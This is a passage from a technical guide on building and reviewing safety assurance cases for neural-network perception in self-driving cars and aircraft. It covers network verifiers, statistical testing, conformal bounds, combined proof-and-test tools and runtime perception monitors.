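If the verifier could use any layer values, it would find combinations that no road image produces. The engineers therefore limit it to the ranges of values, and of differences between neighbouring units, that occurred in the training data. A new image might produce values or differences outside these ranges, so a monitor in the car has to check for this during the drive and raise a warning when it happens.

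With this method, the study proved that the network never suggests driving to the far left in a right-hand bend, as long as the monitor raises no alarm and the classifier is correct. It could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on, and gives a limitation of the network itself as the suspected cause. The training data came from one section of the German A9 motorway.

The classifier can make mistakes too. The study defines γ as the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend that the classifier misses, and assigns the guarantee a probability of 1 − γ. This probability can be high even when the classifier misses many of the bends. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show a right-hand bend and the classifier recognises 40 of them. Then γ is 1 per cent and the guarantee has a probability of 99 per cent, but it does not cover one in five right-hand bends.

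The missing bends may also be the most dangerous. The classifier receives only the information that remains in the network's last layers. If the network fails to detect a bend, perhaps because of glare, those layers may contain no trace of it, in which case the classifier will miss it too. The proof then leaves out an image on which the network is likely to steer wrongly.

The method failed for some conditions. A classifier the researchers trained to recognise traffic in the adjacent lanes did barely better than chance. They explain that a network discards information it does not need for its output, so the last layers may contain nothing about those vehicles. A requirement on the stopped car could fail in the same way if the network did not use the car to choose its path.

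### Whether the images represent the real road

Each method leaves the assurance case with a different version of the claim that its images are representative.

| How engineers define the images | What the assurance case also has to claim |
|---|---|
| Changed photographs | The photographs are typical of the operating domain, and artificial frost affects the network as real frost does |
| Generator | For every state and condition in the domain, the generator can produce an image to which the network responds as it would to the real one |
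| Camera geometry | Nothing that the model leaves out changes the network's output by much |
| Scene program | The simulated images are realistic, and each kind of scene is as frequent as on the real road |
| Learned condition | The classifier recognises the condition in real images, including those on which the network fails |

Researchers have tested these claims only in part. Hu and colleagues repeated their threshold calculation with random subsets containing 60 per cent of their images and obtained similar curves. This result supports using the thresholds for other photographs from the same collection, but it provides no evidence that computer-generated frost resembles frost on a windscreen.

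All the published comparisons above judge the generators against simulated images. Serrano and colleagues used AirSim, Katz and colleagues used the flight simulator X-Plane, and Akinwande and colleagues used CARLA. A structural similarity of 0.823 therefore compares a generator with a simulator and leaves out the further difference between the simulator and a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces, and they propose training on real images as a next step. They also cite research in which failures found in a learned model of this kind also occurred in the real world. That is a good reason to use generators to search for failures, but it does not show that a real camera will cause no others.

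The hallway car shows how much such a gap can matter, although it used LiDAR instead of a camera. It crashed far more often when the reflective surfaces were uncovered, because the LiDAR model did not include reflections. A camera model could omit many more effects than a LiDAR model.

Similarity between images is also an indirect measure, since a network can ignore a large difference in the sky and react to a small one at the edge of a car. Katz and colleagues went a step further and compared the network's position estimates, and the resulting paths of the aircraft, for generated and simulator images. Engineers could make the same comparison with a real camera by recording images from measured positions and generating an image for each. Let r be the real image, g the generated one and d the true distance. Then

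|P(r) − d| ≤ |P(r) − P(g)| + |P(g) − d|

A verifier can bound the last term for all generated images, and Serrano and colleagues bounded it at 0.25 metres. If φ allows an error of 0.5 metres, the network's outputs for the real and the generated image may then differ by up to 0.25 metres.

The comparison can be made only at positions where someone has taken a picture, so this part of the argument remains statistical. If the difference stays within 0.25 metres in 300 independent comparisons, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it exceeds that distance in no more than about 1 per cent of cases. To show in the same way that it does so in no more than one case in a million, they would need about three million comparisons, all within 0.25 metres, even with a complete proof for the generated images.

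## Producing evidence that the network meets the requirement

Under the stopped-car requirement, the network must detect the car at least once in 20 frames, in all but one approach in a million. No single method can support all of this, because a proof does not show how often the images it covers occur on the road, and a test covers only the kinds of approach that engineers sampled. A manufacturer therefore has to decide which evidence will support which part of φ, and then argue that the combined evidence supports the whole of it.

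### How a verifier proves a bound

In many image networks, most neurons multiply each input by a weight, add the results and a constant to get a sum z, and output max(0, z). A verifier must find how large or small the network's output can be for inputs in the set X. It cannot try every input, so it uses bound propagation, which computes limits for the first layer, uses them to compute limits for the second, and continues to the output.

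Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)
y = h₁ − h₂

The requirement is y ≤ 0.6. It is true, because y never exceeds 0.5, but the verifier has to prove it.

The simplest method gives each neuron a fixed range. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is too loose because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂. But h₁ reaches 1 only when x is 1, and h₂ is then 0.5.

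Better verifiers bound each neuron by a straight line in x, which preserves the connection between the two neurons. Over this range, h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≥ (x − 0.5)/2. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels x and gives y ≤ 0.75. This bound is still 0.25 too high because a straight line cannot follow the bend in max(0, x).

Branching removes the bend by splitting the problem at x = 0, and the verifier then treats each half separately. If x ≤ 0, both neurons output 0, so y = 0. If x ≥ 0, h₁ is exactly x and h₂ is at least x − 0.5, so y ≤ 0.5. Both halves meet the requirement, which proves it for the whole range.

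The earlier bound of 0.75 was too loose to settle whether the network meets the requirement, and only a counterexample would refute it. The verifier can keep branching, but each neuron whose input may be positive or negative can double the number of cases. Fifty such neurons could produce about 10¹⁵ cases, and an image network may have many thousands. Verifiers are practical only because tight bounds settle large groups of cases at once.

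### Which perception networks verifiers can handle

An annual competition compares verifiers on the same networks and on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools are converging on the method above, using graphics processors to compute linear bounds and branching. The time limits for all the queries in a benchmark could total at most six hours. The table gives the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on networks that process images.

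| Network | Size | Property | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, 32 × 32 pixels | Local robustness | 100 seconds each | 100 proved, 29 refuted, 71 undecided |
| Vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters, 32 × 32 pixels | Local robustness | 100 seconds each | 125 proved, 75 undecided |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | Local robustness | 480 seconds each | 43 refuted, 2 undecided |
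| Simplified YOLOv2 object detector | 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the object after small pixel changes | 6 hours for all 72 | 61 proved, 11 undecided |
| VGG-16 classifier | 138 million parameters, 150,528 input values | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 6 hours for all 18 | 17 proved, 1 refuted |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters, 32 × 56 pixels | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 6 hours for all 100 | 94 proved, 5 refuted, 1 undecided |
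| Image generator joined to a distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million parameters, 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels | Estimated distance to a car is close to the requested one | 6 hours for all 21 | 9 proved, 12 refuted |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and the tool settled all 18 of its queries, but some of those queries change only a single pixel. The transformers are far smaller, yet the tool left more than a third of their queries undecided. The figures also don't measure what share of ordinary images a verifier could handle, because the organisers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks had removed the images that were easy to prove.

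Most of these properties also differ greatly from φ. The indoor benchmark describes a physical change instead of pixel noise, but its typical camera movement is a hundredth of a millimetre. A car travelling at 25 metres per second moves 250,000 times as far between two frames. The last benchmark in the table is closest to what a braking system needs because it concerns the distance to a car ahead, but its proofs cover only generated images. Only one benchmark had an input roughly as large as a car's camera image, with 1.2 million values. The tools found counterexamples to six of its properties and proved none.

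Memory also limits the size of network that can be verified. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) measures how much memory α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier, NeuralSAT, need as an image classifier gets deeper. With 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, both could handle up to nine of the network's repeated blocks before running out, while ResNet-50, a standard classifier, has 16.

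The remedy proposed there, a program called CoVeNN, applies the logic of the modular pattern inside the network. It splits the network into two or more parts, proves limits on the values that pass from one part to the next, and assumes those limits when it analyses the next part. In a small example, the initial limits on two values at the split are ±5 and ±10, which are too wide to prove the requirement. Sampled inputs produce only values within ±2 and ±4. CoVeNN tries ±3 and ±5, which the verifier cannot prove, then uses the amount by which the proof fails to calculate limits that do hold, ±4 and ±7, which are narrow enough to complete the proof. On seven networks and 140 properties, CoVeNN proved nearly seven times as many properties as the leading verifiers.

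*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extends verification to networks that classify video or label every pixel of an image. The tool can also allow for small changes in a network's weights, which matters when a manufacturer stores them with fewer bits to fit the car's computer. For a network that reads handwritten digits, it proved for 69 of 100 images that the label stays the same if the weights in one layer change by up to 0.2 per cent of their range, which is about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. An earlier method proved this for 13. The tool does not yet model the rounding that occurs when the car's computer does its calculations in such a format.

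### How many tests a failure rate needs

A requirement that permits a certain rate of failure calls for statistical testing. Suppose a network fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who want 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p need enough trials that a network with probability p would pass them all no more than 5 per cent of the time:

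(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 3/p.

| Requirement | Permitted p | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Error in one frame, from the lane-centring study | 0.027 | 110 frames |
| Missed stopped car in one approach | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million approaches |
| Vehicle leaves the safe area in one hour | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million hours |

The last figure corresponds to about 34,000 years of continuous driving, and the manufacturer would have to start again after every change to the car. Deriving a requirement on the network is therefore worthwhile even if it takes a lot of work. However, the 110 frames support only the claim about single frames, not the study's untested assumption about how errors persist.

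Testing one scenario at a time is a compromise between these extremes. Suppose the vehicle may hit a stopped car at most once in 10⁸ hours and meets one every 100 hours. The network can then be allowed to fail in at most one approach in a million. Each approach, from 100 to 52.5 metres, lasts about two seconds, so three million of them take roughly 1,700 hours. That is feasible in simulation, and because each trial is a complete approach, the test includes any errors that persist from frame to frame. The argument also needs separate evidence that vehicles meet stopped cars that rarely and that the simulated approaches resemble real ones.

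A network can fail a trial and still meet the requirement, but a test that allows for failures needs more trials. With p = 0.01, engineers need 299 trials if none fails, 473 if one fails and 628 if two fail. They have to fix the number of trials before they start, as Vin and colleagues do, because someone who keeps testing until the result looks good will overstate the confidence.

Testing many versions causes a similar problem. A network that fails in 2.7 per cent of frames has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the 110-frame test. If developers produce 20 versions with this failure rate and test each on 110 new frames, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. The assurance case should therefore include the number of versions that failed before one passed.

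### Why frames from one drive are not separate trials

A camera running at 100 frames per second records 110 frames in 1.1 seconds. These frames show nearly the same scene, so they are far from being 110 independent trials. Suppose a network finds the lane markings on nine roads out of ten and fails in every frame on the tenth. The network passes with a probability of 90 per cent if all 110 frames come from one road, but only about once in 100,000 tests if they come from 110 different roads chosen at random.

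Engineers can estimate how much information dependent frames contain. If they take m frames from each drive and the errors within a drive have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating an average error rate, n frames are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 frames from each of 100 approaches and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 frames are worth about 190. If the correlation is 1, they are worth only 100, one per approach. The safest choice is to count approaches from the start, and even these may be related if they come from the same road on the same afternoon.

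### Bounding the size of the error

To count failures, engineers must set a tolerance that separates good outputs from bad ones. With conformal prediction, they instead choose how often the error may exceed a bound, and calculate the bound from data.

Suppose they record the error in the estimated distance in 99 approaches, one frame from each, that they did not use for training. They then sort the errors by size. If the error in the next approach is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the extended list, it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error with a probability of at least 95 per cent. If that error is 1.8 metres, the bound is 1.8 metres with 95 per cent coverage. In general, for n recorded errors and a coverage of 1 − α, the bound is the error at position

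⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The method works for any network and any distribution of errors. It does not avoid the cost of rare events, though. For a coverage of all but one in a million, the formula asks for a position beyond the end of the list unless engineers have recorded at least 999,999 errors.

The 95 per cent coverage is an average over all the sets of 99 approaches that engineers might have recorded. For a particular set, the true coverage could easily be 93 per cent. Engineers who want 95 per cent confidence in a coverage of 95 per cent can use the largest of 59 independent errors as the bound. The 59 comes from the earlier formula, with p = 0.05.

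Coverage is also an average over conditions. If the sun is low in a tenth of the approaches, the error could exceed the bound in half of those and never in the others, and coverage would still be 95 per cent. Engineers can reduce this problem by calculating a separate bound for each range of distances or each kind of light. The bound might be 0.5 metres for cars within 30 metres, 1.5 metres between 30 and 60 metres, and 4 metres beyond that. They can then check each bound against the error a perception contract allows at that distance. Zheng and colleagues suggest writing such state-dependent bounds into the interface between perception and the rest of the system. Each range needs enough data of its own, so dividing the conditions too finely makes the bounds wide or impossible to calculate.

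When a contract applies to every estimate, the error bound has to hold for all the frames in an approach together. If each of the 20 frames in an approach has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding its own bound, every approach might contain one such frame. Calculating the bound from only the largest error in each approach solves this. The resulting bound will be wider, but it will cover all 20 frames at once with the stated probability.

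All of this depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the recorded errors and the new one were equally likely to occur in any order. Data recorded in summer do not satisfy it for a car that drives in winter. The car's controller can also violate it. If a new controller follows other vehicles more closely, the camera takes different images, and the old bound may no longer hold even though the network is unchanged.

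The NNV tool uses conformal prediction when a proof would take too long. Tumlin and colleagues explain that this method runs the network on sampled inputs, so the time it needs depends on how long the network takes to run, not on its structure. For a local robustness query, the result means that randomly chosen changes to the image will rarely alter the output. This is much weaker than a proof because an attacker does not choose changes at random, even if a report labels both results "verified".

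### Combining proofs and tests in one argument

Most systems will need both kinds of evidence. Vin and colleagues built ScenicProver to combine them. Engineers divide the system into components and write a contract for each. They can support a contract with simulated tests, with a proof checked by the program Lean, or by assuming that it holds with a stated probability and confidence.

To combine two contracts, the tool adds their failure probabilities and multiplies their confidence levels. If one contract holds with a probability of at least 0.99 and another with at least 0.96, the probability that both hold is at least 0.95. If each figure has a confidence of 99.9 per cent, the combined figure has about 99.8 per cent. Multiplying assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, but even without this assumption the combined confidence would be at least 99.8 per cent.

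ScenicProver's first case study is a braking system that takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar reading is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser reading is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median must be accurate too, whatever the camera reading is. Engineers can prove this without any φ for the camera. Both guarantees apply in 35 per cent of the scenes, so ScenicProver counts those as successes and uses all its simulation time for the other 65 per cent.

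The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It has two position sensors, and the guarantees for both apply in good conditions. The table compares eight hours of simulation with and without the proofs.

| | Braking system | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes covered by proof and assumptions | 35 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Proved minimum probability of safe operation, tests alone | 91.55 per cent | 99.61 per cent |
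| The same with proofs and tests combined | 94.59 per cent | 99.81 per cent |
| Confidence | 99.8 per cent | 99.9 per cent |

For the braking system, 15 minutes of the combined method gave a better bound than eight hours of testing alone. For the drone, if none of the simulations failed, the bounds correspond to about 1,770 scenes for testing alone and 3,630 for the combined method. Skipping 53 per cent of the scenes should allow the same computing time to cover about 2.1 times as many, which is close to the ratio of those two numbers. The proofs therefore roughly doubled the amount of evidence, which is useful but would not be enough to show that a limit of 10⁻⁸ is met.

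The braking result allows a failure in about one scene in 18. More simulation could never show a success rate above 99 per cent, because Vin and colleagues assume only a 99 per cent probability that full braking slows the car as specified. The evidence about perception is weaker still, since the study simulates the camera by adding a little random noise to the true distance. A real network could fail throughout an approach, which independent noise would almost never cause. Vin and colleagues also leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

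ScenicProver's final output is an assurance case written as text. It starts with the claim about the whole system and lists beneath it each rule the tool used to combine contracts, down to the individual proofs, tests and assumptions. If the manufacturer replaces the laser, engineers can trace which claims depended on its guarantee. The proofs are also becoming quicker to produce. Vin and colleagues spent considerable time writing the braking system's proofs by hand, while the AI tool Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean checks the proofs, so Lean should reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it.

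### Allowing for uncertain error rates

In the earlier example of a robot that must stay on a path, the error rates measured on 200 test images were 5 per cent in the centre and 10 per cent at the edge. If these rates are exact, the robot fails within 100 steps with a probability of 0.38. But 200 images give only rough estimates, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 1.6 to 11.3 per cent for the centre and 4.9 to 17.6 per cent for the edge.

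A conservative perception model keeps these intervals and computes the worst result that any rates within them could produce. For the robot, the probability of failure could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.84, and an assurance case would have to use 0.84. Confidence in that bound would be at least 90 per cent rather than complete, because either interval may miss the true rate. More test images would narrow the range. The intervals account for the uncertainty due to a small sample, but not for errors that persist from step to step or a change in the weather.

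*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* addresses a change of environment. Engineers first use recorded runs, a known controller and known vehicle dynamics to build a model that represents error rates as intervals. A model checker then computes the worst-case probability of failure, β. Finally, engineers collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the true error rates there lie within the old intervals. They can then claim with confidence 1 − γ that the system is safe in the new environment with a probability of at least 1 − β.

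Suppose the robot moves to a darker building, where its network misses the edge in 8 of 50 images, or 16 per cent. That rate is just inside the old interval of 4.9 to 17.6 per cent. If the engineers considered every rate equally likely before seeing these images, the probability that the true rate lies inside the interval is about 55 per cent. The old guarantee may still hold, but this evidence is too weak to rely on. The engineers can collect more images, or widen the intervals and accept a higher β.

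The method was tried on a simulated vehicle that follows waypoints and on the "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a weak car must build up speed between two hills. In the mountain car, a vision network estimates the position, while the controller receives the exact speed. The validation step reliably distinguished environments like the original from altered ones. Both systems are far simpler than a road vehicle, whose error rates may depend on dozens of conditions, each needing its own interval.

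### How a tool's result enters the argument

A verifier's report shows that a program ran and printed "unsatisfiable". For this to support φ, the argument also needs claims about the program and how engineers used it. They can write these claims as a reusable pattern that states the tool's assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. For each run, they fill in the details and support every assumption. The table applies the pattern to a proof that a network's distance estimate is within 0.25 metres on generated images.

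| Part of the pattern | Content for this run | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The network in the file is the one in the car | Version records and a checksum |
| Input | The query describes the intended distances and the negated requirement | Review, and a trial run on a network known to fail |
| Assumption | The tool handles every type of layer in the file correctly | Documentation and test cases |
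| Assumption | Rounding in the car's computer does not use up the margin in the proof | Separate numerical analysis |
| Guarantee | If the tool reports "unsatisfiable", no input in the set violates the requirement | Evidence that the tool makes no false claims of proof |
| Output | The tool reported "unsatisfiable" for every part of the set | Log files |

Verifiers make mistakes, so the guarantee needs real support. Kaulen and colleagues included a benchmark in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find. The winning tool found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of the false properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, NNV reported 190 proofs, of which 19 counted as wrong when the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the limit by no more than a millionth.

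The organisers introduced this tolerance because rounding could make the same input violate a property on one computer but not on another. A manufacturer can guard against such cases by requiring a margin in the proof and by running a second, independently developed verifier. In the longer term, Kaulen and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check.

The same pattern works for statistical tools. A program that calculates a confidence limit assumes that the trials were independent, that they came from the stated distribution and that engineers fixed their number in advance. If the argument lists these assumptions as claims, each needs its own support, and any claim without it is marked as undeveloped. Otherwise a reader may see "95 per cent confidence" without learning that all the images came from a single drive.

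### Matching requirements to evidence

| Kind of requirement | Suitable evidence | Strength of the resulting claim |
|---|---|---|
| The output stays the same under small changes to a given image | Network verifier | Certain for those changes to that image, if the tool is correct |
| The error stays within a limit for a range of distances and lighting | Verifier joined to an image generator or camera model | Certain for the modelled images and statistical for real ones |
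| The error rate per frame is below a limit | Labelled frames from independent drives | Holds with the stated confidence for the conditions sampled |
| Long runs of misses are rare | Complete, independent approaches, mostly in simulation | Holds with the stated confidence if the simulator is realistic |
| The error is within a bound that varies with distance | Conformal prediction for each range of distances | Holds for the stated share of cases while conditions stay the same |
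| The closed loop is safe with a given probability | Contracts supported by proofs, tests and assumptions, or a model with intervals for the error rates | Limited by the weakest contract and by the accuracy of the vehicle model |
| The car slows down outside its permitted conditions | Proof for the control code, and tests of whether the network reports "unknown" | Certain once the network reports "unknown", but only statistical for whether it does |

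## Reviewing the finished argument

A reviewer has to accept a finished assurance case, reject it or ask for more evidence. Much of what can go wrong in the perception part concerns φ, so the checks below start there. This order saves work, because there is little point in examining test results for a requirement that would not keep the vehicle safe.

| Check | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
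| 1. φ means the same in both branches | One branch counts missed objects and the other counts missed frames, or they use different tolerances |
| 2. φ is enough to keep the vehicle safe | The reviewer can describe a network that meets φ and still causes a crash |
| 3. The evidence covers the stated conditions | The requirement names a condition for which there are no tests or proofs |
| 4. Proofs, tests and simulations remain separate | A single score stands for several kinds of evidence |
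| 5. Retraining the network reopens the right claims and no others | Results for the old network support the new one, or the manufacturer cannot list the claims that depend on the network |

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend writing doubts into the case as "defeaters". A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a recorded approach in which the network missed the stopped car in all 20 frames. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, for example that all the test images come from one motorway. The developer answers each defeater with further claims or evidence, which become part of the case. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest drafting a counter-case against a claim.

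### Whether φ is clear and sufficient

BSI's worked example for ISO/PAS 8800 is useful for practising the first two checks. In it, Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, considers a car that has to recognise stop signs. A safety analysis of the vehicle gives the number of signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. From this number, the frame rate, the decision software and the braking distance, engineers derive three requirements on the network:

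- It detects stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The vehicle analysis is based on the number of signs missed, but the 95 per cent figure refers to frames. If the car passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles, a network that reaches 95 per cent might find all of them or miss ten completely, depending on how the missed frames cluster. A reviewer therefore needs to see the calculation that converts missed signs to missed frames, including its assumption about clustering.

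Hawkins evidently intends the requirement on false detections to mean that more than 99 per cent of frames must be free of them. Read literally, however, it forbids only a false-detection rate above 99 per cent, so a network that reports a nonexistent stop sign in 98 frames out of 100 would pass. Even the intended limit allows almost 360 false detections an hour at ten frames per second. The decision software determines whether the car brakes for them.

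To check whether φ is sufficient, a reviewer can try to design the worst network that still meets it. The 95 per cent requirement gives a frame at 79 metres the same weight as a frame at 5 metres. A car travelling at 25 metres per second on a wet road, where it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, needs 78.1 metres to stop. If the network misses the sign only between 80 and 76 metres, it misses no more than 5 per cent of the frames, but the car starts braking at 76 metres and passes the sign at about 4 metres per second. The requirement could still be sufficient for a slower car or better brakes, but then the assumed speed and deceleration must be stated in the case.

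### Whether the evidence covers the conditions

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical aircraft system that can serve as an example for the third check. The system steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate neural network, which estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and the angle between the aircraft and the runway. The paper classifies a failure of the whole system as catastrophic.

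Paul and colleagues require the perception subsystem to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centre line during approach and landing. The requirement sets no tolerance and omits the sideways distance, although the system steers by both values. The training and test images come from a simulated aircraft moving along one runway, with a camera on the right wing, so they provide no evidence for other runways, the other two cameras, or the approach, when the aircraft is still in the air. Paul and colleagues use the system to try out a form of argument and do not seek approval for the system itself. In a real case, each of these gaps would be a reason to send the argument back.

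The test results also differ between lighting conditions. For the network trained on all conditions, the error score was 3.2 in the morning, 3.7 in the afternoon, 2.7 under cloud and 15.7 at night. A reviewer who saw only the average, about 6.4, would miss that the night score is nearly five times the mean of the other three. The score also combines squared errors in metres with squared errors in degrees, so a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the network misjudges the aircraft's position or its heading at night.

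According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers who find that a system meets its requirements for only part of its input space to report this to the team responsible for the vehicle. That team can then restrict the operating domain or add another safeguard. A reviewer who sees in the test results that the system performed poorly under some condition should look for this report and the decision that followed.

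Two other faults are easy to miss because they do not appear in the results. The data used to develop the network may overlap with the data for the final tests, or images may be processed differently in training, testing and flight. Paul and colleagues' requirements prohibit both. Their network receives images of 8 by 16 pixels, which a program produces by cropping and shrinking the originals and adjusting their brightness. If the aircraft's software adjusts the brightness differently, the network is tested on inputs it never receives in flight.

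### Why unlike evidence does not add up to one score

Suppose a manufacturer has a proof that covers all generated images, a test in which the network was right in 99 per cent of recorded frames, and a simulation in which the car stopped in 95 per cent of approaches. Averaging 100, 99 and 95 to get "98 per cent assurance" would be meaningless, because the first figure is a percentage of generated images, the second of recorded frames and the third of simulated approaches. The proof also doesn't make up for the one simulated approach in 20 that ended in a crash.

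Reviewers can combine numbers when the argument states how the corresponding claims are related. For example, Vin and colleagues add the failure probabilities of two contracts because the system is safe whenever both hold. Taking an average has no such justification. Bloomfield and colleagues call the rules for calculating with confidence "very much a research topic" and expect reviewers will often have to judge in words whether serious doubt remains. Zheng and colleagues still listed combining evidence as an open problem in 2026.

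Zheng and colleagues also point out that a proved property of a network provides practical assurance only if it is connected to a system requirement. A reviewer can test this by removing one piece of evidence and checking which claim loses its support. If no claim does, the evidence adds nothing to the argument. Proofs of local robustness often fail this test in a case whose φ is about missed cars, even though they look impressive.

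### Which claims a change reopens

The modular pattern should make it clear which parts of the case a change affects. The table gives the usual answers for three changes.

| Part of the case | Network retrained | Weaker brakes fitted | Night driving added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation of φ | Keep, unless the new network fails in a new way | Redo | Check for new hazards |
| Argument that the vehicle is safe if φ holds | Keep | Redo | Extend to speeds and behaviour at night |
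| Proofs and tests of the network | Redo | Keep if they also establish the new φ | Add night images |
| Generator or simulator that defines the images | Keep | Keep | Extend |
| Conditions learned from the network's inner layers | Redo | Keep | Extend |
| Alarm thresholds of monitors that read the network's outputs or inner layers | Redo | Check | Redo |

The reviewer should check the labelled images more carefully than the table suggests. Developers often retrain a network on images that it got wrong in a test. Those images are then training data, so the repeated test needs new ones. If the second test report lists the same images as the first and shows a better result, the reviewer should ask which images the developers used for retraining.

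Zheng and colleagues recommend treating the contract for a perception component as a versioned document that changes with the network, the training data, the operating domain and the evidence from use. A reviewer can then compare version numbers. A test report for version 3 does not support a claim about version 4, however small the change.

### What a monitor can observe on the road

On the road, the car will meet conditions that nobody tested, and there is no ground truth to compare the network's output with. A monitor is a program that looks for indirect signs of misperception while the car is driving.

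Some misses can be detected a few seconds later. If the radar of the emergency-braking car detects a stopped car at 30 metres and the network has not reported it by then, the network missed it. The manufacturer can collect such cases from all its cars and compare their frequency with the limit in φ. This check comes too late to help as the car approaches that obstacle, and it covers only obstacles that the radar detects.

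Berk (2018) uses the overlap between sensors to estimate their error rates without ground truth. For example, suppose a camera and a radar both detect the same 9,500 obstacles, the camera alone detects another 300, and the radar alone another 190. If their errors are independent, both sensors missed about 300 × 190 / 9,500 = 6 more. But if fog affects both sensors, the true number might be 60, and the records would look the same. Berk notes that the problem of dependent errors between different types of sensor is not fully solved.

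A computed assumption can also serve as a monitor if it refers only to the network's outputs. For the corridor robot of Păsăreanu and colleagues, a small program can count the "left" and "right" reports and raise an alarm if a new report makes the difference between the counts too large, before the controller acts on that report. This monitor detects dangerous sequences, so harmless errors don't trigger it, but a network that is stuck on "centre" doesn't trigger it either.

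An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input is unlike the training data. In the runway system, each network has an input filter meant to do this. If the filter rejects an image, the network produces no estimate. Paul and colleagues classify both a dangerously wrong estimate and the loss of estimates from all three cameras as catastrophic, so rejecting too many images is as unsafe as rejecting too few. They list the definition of an abnormal image as an open question.

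Even a perfect filter would let through some ordinary images that the network gets wrong. Paul and colleagues therefore use three networks and require the flight management system to announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This requirement also needs a tolerance, because three estimated angles will almost never be identical. If two networks make the same mistake, perhaps because of a misleading runway marking, the system announces nothing. In the version of the system without a human supervisor, an announcement helps only if another component then takes control.

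Other monitors measure the surroundings instead of the image. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, consider a self-parking car that must avoid pedestrians. They trace the causes of a possible collision back to measurable conditions such as light, fog, rain and speed. While the car is driving, a probabilistic model combines these measurements with what is known about the network and its data to estimate how likely the object detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

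They also learn the limits of the operating domain from simulated drives, and their example shows why a person has to check that such rules make sense together, even if a program can apply each one exactly. As printed, one rule excludes speeds above about 44 kilometres per hour in certain light, while another accepts speeds above about 57 in the same light if there is little rain. A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour in those conditions is therefore both inside and outside the domain. In heavier rain, at speeds above 57, the rules accept visibility below about 2.6 kilometres and reject better visibility.

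Practitioners also find it hard to recognise when a car leaves its operating domain. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study with 19 participants from five companies, lists this among the main challenges.

### What missed alarms do to the claim

Suppose the network fails in a fraction p of approaches, the monitor misses a fraction m of those failures, and every alarm leads to a safe stop. The car then fails in a fraction p × m of approaches. If the network fails once in 10,000 approaches and the car's limit is one failure in a million, the monitor may miss at most 1 per cent of the network's failures.

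Showing that a monitor meets this target takes a lot of testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than 1 per cent of failures, engineers need 299 independent failures, all of which it catches. A network that fails once in 10,000 approaches produces 299 failures in about three million approaches, which is as much driving as a direct test of the one-in-a-million limit would take. Engineers can reduce this effort only by provoking failures, for example in simulation. The case then needs a claim that the provoked failures resemble natural ones, because a monitor tested on noisy images may miss a car with an unusual shape.

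The false-alarm rate also needs a limit. If the monitor raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the approaches that the network handles correctly, 10,000 approaches will produce about 100 false alarms and one genuine alarm. Each false alarm may make the car brake in front of other traffic. Raising the alarm threshold reduces the number of false alarms, but the monitor will then usually miss more failures. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

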